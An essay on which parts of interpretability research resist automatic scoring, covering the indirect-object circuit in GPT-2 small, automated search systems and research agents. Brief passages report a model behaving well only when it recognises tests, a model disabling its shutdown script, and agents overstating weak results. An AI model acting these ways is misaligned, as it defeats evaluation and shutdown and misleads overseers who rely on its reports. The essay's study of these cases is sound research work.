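# Interpretability subtasks that resist automatic scoring

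## What are the parts of an interpretability project, and which of them can a machine score?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers decide how a network trains, but they do not write the procedure it ends up following. That procedure is encoded in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find it by studying the network's internal computations as well as its outputs. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

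Some of the work in an interpretability project is easy to grade by machine. A program can confirm that the code runs, or measure how much of a model's performance survives when most of its parts are switched off. These are automatic scores, which a program computes without a person judging the work. Other work has no automatic score, or has one that measures something else. Following one project from start to finish is the easiest way to see which parts are which. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a good example. It investigates how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

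### Activations, features and circuits

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For each token, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. The values the model computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

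Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it distributes weights over that token and the ones before it, reads mostly from the positions with high weights (it "attends" to them), and writes a transformed copy of what it read into the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. An MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

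The obvious thing to examine is a single neuron, one of the hidden values inside an MLP. Unfortunately many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to stand for one concept each. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It takes an activation vector *h*. An encoder multiplies *h* by a learned matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, which produces a much longer list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero. That list is the sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

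*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

In the standard design, training minimises the squared error between *h* and *ĥ* plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which keeps the code sparse. Other designs cap the number of active items, commonly at between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. A program can report the reconstruction error, the number of active items, and how much worse the model's predictions get when *ĥ* replaces *h*. These numbers don't show what a direction means, so a person or another language model has to read the passages on which the direction is active and propose a concept.

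A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Supporting that claim requires interventions, which change an internal value while the model runs. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt but overwrites a component's activation with the value it took on a different prompt, then checks how the output changes. A knockout replaces the activation with something uninformative, such as its average over many prompts.

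Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed several circuit projects and found the same workflow in each. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the network, then patch repeatedly to remove the parts that do not matter. They then work out what the remaining parts do, and repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or division until they are satisfied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, which is much the same sequence without the initial choice of behaviour.

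### Picking the behaviour

In the example sentence, the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Once the researchers had chosen the task, they could measure nearly everything. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

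Even this number depends on the definition of success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task partly because a one-token answer is easy to score, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The 99.3% figure counts an answer as correct whenever the model ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks other words above both, which may explain much of the gap.

So a program can establish that the model performs the task and how reliably, but nobody computed whether the task was worth the effort. The team made a reasonable bet that it was, based on an analogy with biology: detailed study of a model organism teaches us about other species, and detailed study of one narrow behaviour might likewise teach us about neural networks more broadly.

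### Picking the units and tracing the circuit

The units in this project were attention heads, each treated separately at each token position. Conmy and colleagues list several levels of detail that circuit researchers use, from whole heads and MLPs, through the separate inputs to each head, down to individual neurons. A team today might use SAE features instead.

Wang and colleagues chose not to intervene on MLPs in their main experiments, and this affected their explanation of the model. In early checks, the model still performed the task well without any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when all the later MLPs were knocked out together. A program can easily produce that result, but the researchers had to decide what to make of it. They left the MLPs for future work and explained the model's behavior in terms of attention heads.

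After fixing the units, the team worked backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching that they call path patching. For each head, they replaced only what it sends directly to the output, using its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, and kept the other heads at their original values. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. It did so for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, the second the head). Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference in favour of the right name. The team then looked for earlier heads that influence these five, and repeated the step back towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups, covering 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

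Researchers have automated this step more convincingly than any other. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues starts with the whole network and works from output to input. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities drift from those of the full model. If the drift grows by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. On another GPT-2 small task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a larger number, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

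ACDC still needs a person to supply the behaviour, the division into units, the corrupted prompts and the threshold, and its results can depend heavily on these choices. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did badly when patching with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when patching with zeros. It also returns only a list of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) contrasts searches of this kind with manual discovery, where researchers alternate between locating components, interpreting their roles and evaluating the resulting hypothesis.

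### Guessing what the parts do

After finding that head 9.9 matters, a researcher still has to work out what it does. Wang and colleagues looked at where the three strongest heads attend and found an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They guessed that these heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and named them "name movers".

A guess this specific can be tested. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it pushed the output towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. The team also defined a "copy score", which measures how often a name appears among the top five predictions when a head is simulated as attending perfectly to it. The score was above 95% for the name movers and below 20% for an average head. A program calculated the correlation and the copy scores, but only after somebody had thought of copying as a possible role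 and designed ways to measure it.

The team identified the other groups similarly. It found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and called them S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject). By feeding these heads altered signals, the team separated two kinds of information in their output, the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence. Position mattered more than twice as much as identity. Heads in still earlier layers detect the repetition. Some of these are induction heads, a known type that continues repeated sequences, though their original description did not cover this role.

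When the team knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over. They do not know why the model has these backups, but they suspect a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

Role labels can also change after publication. The team called head 10.7 a "negative name mover" because it writes against the name it attends to, and speculated that it helps the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) later gave a more general account, in which the head lowers a prediction made by earlier layers when the predicted word has already appeared in the text. Both the old label and the new account fit the earlier measurements.

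### Deciding that the account is right

Wang and colleagues took validation more seriously than most earlier work had, and defined three scores for it. The first, faithfulness, compares the logit difference of the whole model with that of the circuit running alone, with everything outside it knocked out. The whole model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap between the two was 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

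They did not rely on this score alone, because a model could contain two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the job. An explanation that found only one would score perfectly but miss half the mechanism. To catch this, their second score, completeness, measures whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are knocked out of both. Their third, minimality, measures whether each head in the circuit makes a difference under some knockout.

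Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness result depended on how thorough the search was. Random knockouts, and knockouts of one group at a time, showed only small differences between the circuit and the model. An optimiser searching for the worst case found sets of heads where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

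The paper also tests a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, which came within 0.1 of the full model's performance. On faithfulness alone, it looks at least as good as the larger circuit. The paper favors the larger one because the simpler one did much worse under random and group knockouts, though both did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

Finally, they used the explanation to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose wrongly more often. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect. This is decent evidence, although they concede that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit.

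All three scores measure behavioural faithfulness or something close to it, which is agreement between the outputs an explanation predicts and the model's outputs. The team wanted explanatory faithfulness, which is agreement between the steps an explanation describes and the steps the model takes, and none of the scores can establish that. They weighed the scores, the tests of individual heads and the failures they knew about, and concluded that the explanation was well supported but had gaps, though another careful reader could weigh the same evidence differently.

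### The four subtasks that remain

Take away everything a program did, or could have done, and four pieces of work are left:

1. choosing which behaviours to explain;
2. choosing the units in which to explain them;
3. proposing hypotheses about what those units do;
4. judging whether an explanation describes the mechanism the model really uses.

These tasks are fuzzy, which means they lack clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Pruning connections against a fixed threshold, by contrast, is a crisp task.

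In 2022 the distinction made little practical difference, because people did all the work. Now research agents, language models that plan and run experiments with tools over many steps, do much of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, since superseded, that was given circuits from six published analyses, including the indirect-object circuit, and asked to explain their components. In each round the agent reads its latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. For instance, to test whether a head responds only to acts of giving, it wrote a new prompt in which Sarah talks to somebody instead. The study analysed every component three times, and the agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 per analysis of a component. So agents already attempt the third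 subtask. But people still chose the behaviours and supplied the circuits, and the grading relied on published human explanations, some of which the agent may have remembered.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a similar division of labour in its daily use of agents. In software, an agent can keep working until the test suite passes. Research has no equivalent "verifiable reward", as Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* puts it, so an agent struggles to tell when an experiment is finished or whether its result is correct. The company's agents tended to present weak results as meaningful signal, and sometimes mistook an obvious bug for a breakthrough. Goodfire expects better models to avoid many of these mistakes. For now, its agents produce experiments faster than its researchers can check them, and human validation has become the main bottleneck. A lab can let agents make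 a thousand attempts and keep the best if the attempts can be scored automatically. Otherwise somebody has to read them all, and that increasingly decides which parts of the work a lab can hand over.

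## Can machines make discoveries where nothing scores the result automatically?

Computers have already found new mathematics by making huge numbers of attempts and keeping the ones that scored best. A common view in AI research is that progress will be fast wherever a program can grade the results and slow elsewhere. If so, people will keep doing the four leftover subtasks of an interpretability project much longer than the rest of the work. The prediction of slow progress is harder to establish than the successes, because few people have tested agents on research that can't be scored automatically.

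### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* puts the view in its boldest form. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

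1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions from worse to better, where a bare pass or fail would not.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can make an enormous number of these adjustments if each check takes seconds, but hardly any if each takes a year. If the checks are noisy, training sometimes rewards wrong answers.

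Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that most of those benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei notes, a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if it fails the first four conditions, so the record contains few tests of AI systems on hard-to-verify tasks. The law predicts that AI will lag on such tasks, but not by how much.

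People can also make a task easier to verify by writing test cases or an answer key in advance. Thorough test cases make a programming exercise trivial to grade, and an answer key does the same for a competition problem, but nobody can write an answer key for an unsolved problem.

### What makes a result hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, because experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Drawing out the implications of a research paper is fuzzy. Tasks often combine the two. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model appears to have a crisp task, but it has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous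 transcripts.

A model can be trained on a fuzzy task if people judge the results reliably. It is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so their judgements make a good training signal. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much then, because they tend to make the same mistake. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, without much evidence for it.

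These terms describe how well people can judge a result. It also matters why judging is difficult, because the remedies are different.

Some results are hard to check only because the checking takes a lot of work, such as rerunning a large experiment or reading a thousand pages. Everyone knows what a success would look like. Falling computing costs and better tools make this work easier, and I expect machines to take over such tasks relatively early.

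Other results are easy to check, but only after a long wait. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about business strategies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). We can eventually see whether a strategy made money, but training on that outcome is slow, and examples are scarce.

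Other results are unsafe to check by trying them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the result may not carry over to people, and testing it directly on a patient may kill them. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, faces an extreme version of this trade-off because nobody can safely test whether a superhuman system is dangerous by releasing it.

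Finally, a task may have no agreed criterion for success. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from those with clear goals that are hard to check. More money and time will not resolve an unclear goal, because people disagree about what to spend them on.

The same question can belong to different groups in different fields. "Is this a good research idea?" is a fuzzy question when it is first asked. The alignment-team note points out that in work on AI capabilities, benchmark scores eventually provide the answer, so the verdict is only late. An idea about alignment may never get such a verdict, at least not safely.

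### Searching with a score

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, showed how much a machine can discover when it has a good automatic score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, where 3 and 6 also count as zero. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6, and at *n* = 8 there are roughly 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities.

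Checking a proposed set is easy. For any two lists, exactly one other list completes a forbidden triple, so a program can check each pair to see whether that other list is also in the set. A set of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

FunSearch works as follows:

1. A person writes the scoring program and a skeleton of the solution. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The function that assigns the priorities is the only part left to improve, and it starts out as a constant.
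2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function from a database, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
3. A language model writes the next version.
4. The scoring program runs it. FunSearch throws away versions that crash, take too long or build an invalid set, and stores the others with their scores.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea. Every four hours, it discards the half of the populations with the worst results and restarts each from the best program in a surviving population.

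FunSearch used a fast language model rather than a slower, better one, and the model had no special training on the problem. It produced about a million samples. At *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large, and no mathematician had to read the output of the other 136.

People still contributed an insight that the score could not provide. On a related problem, a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with *n*, the search raised the best known value from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Reading a program to see what it does is a small piece of interpretability work, and here it led to a larger improvement than the first search had.

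*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) succeeds FunSearch and runs the same loop on a larger scale. FunSearch rewrote one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files. It uses stronger language models, needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and can use around 100 hours of computing time to grade a single candidate. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. A scheduling rule it discovered for Google's data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

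These scores took some care to design. For the matrix problem, the evaluator rounds every number in a candidate to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that an approximate solution can't pass for an exact one. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which introduces AlphaEvolve to mathematicians, cautions that the system optimises whatever the scoring code measures. Users can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to code, such as simplicity, but the main score and the problem itself both come from a person. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user has to supply a description of the goal, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. The paper compares this to ordinary science, where many details of an experiment only emerge once it is under way.

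Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic metric a limitation as well as an advantage, since it rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Later systems have only partly relaxed this requirement. According to *CVEvolve* (2026), even those that add literature research and debugging to the loop still assume that somebody has written an evaluation function and collected the data for it. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, says that AlphaEvolve outputs only code, so people have to interpret its discoveries and write them up.

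### Checking proofs by machine

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because a proof is either right or wrong, and they saw no clear way to give partial credit for a near miss. This has turned out to be a smaller obstacle than it looked. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded reward, so a system can still learn by practising on many theorems.

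Software can also check proofs very reliably. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts proofs among the tasks where AI agents are improving fastest, because an agent can keep generating and checking attempts until one is accepted. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that they scored 28 points out of 42, in the silver-medal range, though they took far longer on some problems than human contestants are allowed.

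Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that an expert has to certify a mathematical proof unless a computer can confirm it without human help. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as encoded, but a person still has to confirm that the encoding matches the intended statement. Lean's check also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Most fields have nothing like Lean. *The Calibration Turn* lists complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as areas where researchers often lack clear, low-noise evaluators that take few resources to run.

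### Agents without a scorer

Most tests of research agents give them a number to improve, so these tests cannot show how agents perform without one. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but conference review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

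Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's own authors to grade its work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The team did this with two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other involved building a detector for changes in the character of the data fed to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra money for GPUs and full web access.

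The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and needed human help with only one technical fault. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1. They liked the agents' initial hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then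 argued in its paper that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts had shown very little about what was possible.

A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished PDF, reviewed each of the agents' drafts as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. So the lack of a score can't be the whole explanation. The agents received fairly accurate criticism and used it poorly, partly because the serious objections came in a long list alongside trivial ones.

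The team repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent framework and saw much the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

These results support only limited conclusions, partly because the study covered just two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Nobody gave human researchers the same question and the same six days, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the deadline, though the unspent budgets suggest that more time would not have helped much. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, including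 Opus 5.

Even so, a similar setup with an older model succeeded at an engineering task. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, it built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. An agent can see whether an app works or crashes. The contrast fits Wei's law, although building an app and answering a research question also differ in many other ways.

### Can agents acquire judgement anyway?

Skill learned on tasks that can be checked automatically might carry over to those that can't. Language models already do reasonably well at some tasks that no program can grade. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports steady partial progress on a single research-reproduction task across 12 models released over three years, which a verdict of useful or useless would have hidden. Kirgis and colleagues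 saw a hint of similar progress, since the papers from pilot runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off were too poor to send to the graders. Two rejections therefore show where the agents stood in mid-2026 but give very little evidence of how fast they are improving.

Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical about carry-over. Writing is a fuzzy task, but they think models do it well because people can judge writing reliably and have given models a great deal of feedback on it. They also argue that a lab could have trouble telling whether carry-over had worked, even if it had. If a developer trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will become good at designing new ones, somebody still has to judge the new designs, which nobody could do reliably in the first place.

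A more direct route is to train on human verdicts. The AI reviews in Kirgis's study suggest that models have already learned much of what referees look for, and a reliable AI reviewer would supply the missing score. The study doesn't show whether these reviewers are reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Carlsmith observes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer first has to decide whose verdicts to use. If experts share a blind spot, the trained model will probably inherit it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be ones that reviewers miss.

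History gives the best reason to doubt that discovery needs an automatic score. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether without one, after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that although individual judgement in science is often poor, repeated testing corrects it over time. They add that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are not.

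I think this objection refutes the strong claim that machines can't discover anything without an automatic evaluator. If people can make discoveries by experiment and argument, there is no obvious reason why machines never could. But it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a lab without a fast and trustworthy check loses most of the advantage that made FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work, because it can't run 140 searches and ignore 136 of them. Agents would then have to work more as human scientists do, by choosing a few experiments well, and the agents in Kirgis's study were bad at this.

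### Where interpretability falls

Carlsmith sorts research into three domains by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people judge results by a metric. The standard example is training a model to predict internet text. Another is Anthropic's 2026 experiment with agents that improve how a strong model learns from a weaker one. In normal empirical science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what to try next. These questions are fuzzy, but scientists have a good record of agreeing on them because they can keep ruling out answers with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research and more worried about automating the conceptual kind.

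Carlsmith treats interpretability as empirical, and imagines AI researchers doing circuit analysis on a vast scale. This view has a lot of merit. He notes that neuroscience makes slower progress because researchers have limited experimental access to the brain. Interpretability researchers can read every activation in a network, change any of them and rerun the same input as often as they like. Wang and colleagues only had to run the model to test their prediction about a second mention of Mary.

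This access helps some of the four remaining subtasks more than others. Proposing hypotheses comes closest to normal science, since a specific guess about an attention head usually implies an experiment that could refute it. It takes longer to find out whether the guess was interesting.

Researchers can only tell later whether they chose a good behaviour to explain. They were still using the indirect-object task in 2026, but partly because it is easy to score, so its continued use is ambiguous evidence that Wang and colleagues chose well.

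Choosing the units into which to divide a network is partly an empirical question and partly a conceptual one. Experiments can show that one division gives shorter explanations and another gives more accurate ones, but researchers have to agree on what the units are for before experiments can show whether brevity or accuracy matters more.

Judging whether an explanation is right seems to me to lie between empirical and conceptual research. Two accounts of head 10.7 fitted the same early measurements, and in a case like that a cleverer experiment may decide between them. But both explanations may pass every test anyone can think of, and then researchers have to argue about what should count as the real mechanism. If a developer relies on an explanation when deciding whether to release a powerful model, it is also unsafe to check that judgement by releasing the model and seeing what happens.

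Wei's conditions are a useful test of any score meant to turn these judgements into number-go-up work. The faithfulness score for circuits is fast, scales to many candidates and ranks them on a continuous scale. But it falls short on the low-noise condition, because it doesn't closely track the quality that researchers care about. In the indirect-object study, an automated search that kept whichever circuit scored best on faithfulness would have chosen the simpler of the two, which Wang and colleagues had good reasons to reject.

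## Can a score decide which behaviours deserve explaining?

When Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task, they could not have known that they would find backup heads. Much of the value of explaining a behaviour lies in what the explanation reveals, which nobody knows when choosing the behaviour.

The value of explaining a behaviour also depends on what the explanation is for. A company about to release a model may want to know why it behaves differently in tests. A linguist may care more about how it handles pronouns, while somebody who builds circuit-finding tools needs a behaviour with a small, tidy mechanism. These people could agree on every fact about the three behaviours and still rank them differently. Until somebody states a purpose, there is no correct ranking for a score to match, and even with a purpose, any ranking is a prediction of how useful each explanation will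 be.

Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute. Bowkis and colleagues classify judging which research directions are worth pursuing as a hard-to-supervise task, one where people's judgement is systematically flawed. That makes proxy scores tempting, and several exist.

### Counting, predicting and comparing

The simplest proxy is how often a behaviour occurs. A program samples thousands of conversations, a classifier flags those that show the behaviour, and the rate is the score. This favours behaviours that affect many users and undervalues rare ones with serious consequences. The score also depends heavily on which conversations are sampled.

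Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic ran into the sampling problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they associated with being evaluated. This partly suppressed the recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Ranking behaviours by their frequency on the original tests would have put this misbehaviour last.

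Another option is to measure how badly current understanding predicts the behaviour. A person or a simple theory assigns a probability to each possible output in advance. The score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to what the model actually did. An output given a 90% probability adds 0.1 to the total, and one given 1% adds 4.6. High scores show where understanding fails, but they can also reflect noise. If a model assigns two synonyms equal probability, which one it prints is random, and no explanation of the model would predict the outcome. Scoring predictions of the model's probabilities, rather than of single outputs, removes this problem. The score still depends on the predictor, since a behaviour that surprises a newcomer may be familiar to a specialist.

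A program can also compare two versions of a model and look for behaviours that changed. Google DeepMind describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, which members of its team supervised, that compared a base model with a reasoning model. A base model has only learned to predict text, whereas further training has taught a reasoning model to think at length before answering. At each token of the reasoning model's output, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions:

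KL = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

Here *p*(*t*) is the reasoning model's probability for token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.01, that token contributes about 2 to the sum. A token with the same probability under both models contributes nothing.

The divergence was close to zero almost everywhere. It was large mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but often failed to do so at the right time. To test this, they had the base model write the answers while the reasoning model occasionally prompted it to backtrack,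 and this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The score led to a good target here, though a person still had to notice what the flagged tokens had in common. It would have missed any behaviour that both versions share, including a dangerous one carried over from the old model. A trivial change of style can also score highly.

The proxy closest to what a safety team cares about is how much the behaviour matters to a decision. Economists would calculate the value of information, which is the probability that an explanation changes the decision multiplied by how much better the new decision would be. If an explanation has a 5% chance of stopping a release that would do 200 units of harm, it is worth 10 units. An explanation with a 50% chance of preventing 4 units of harm is worth 2. The arithmetic is simple, but a person has to guess every number in it.

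These guesses can be very wrong. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, which would matter a great deal to a developer. The team read the model's reasoning and found it was confused, because the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Nobody could have reliably estimated the value of that explanation before finding it. Such a score also omits the value of knowledge for decisions nobody has thought of yet.

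### Asking whether a behaviour is interesting

Mathematicians face a similar problem because a computer can generate endless true statements, most of them dull. Programs that invent concepts and conjectures have therefore needed a measure of interestingness since the 1970s. In 2000, Colton, Bundy and Walsh surveyed five such programs in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* and found six recurring criteria for interestingness: empirical plausibility, novelty, surprise, applicability, complexity and relevance to the user's task.

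The earliest of the five, Douglas Lenat's AM, started with 115 elementary concepts and 242 rules of thumb. It kept an agenda of up to 4,000 possible tasks. The rules gave numerical reasons why a task was interesting, and AM combined these in a fixed weighted sum to choose the next one. One rule favoured concepts that AM had derived in more than one way, and another marked a concept as dull if repeated attempts had found few examples.

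AM's scores depended on people more than they appeared to. A user could mark a concept as interesting by naming it, and AM would then favour related concepts. By Colton and colleagues' count, 33 of the 43 rules for assessing a concept pass on interest from somewhere else, so a single expression of interest from the user could steer the whole theory.

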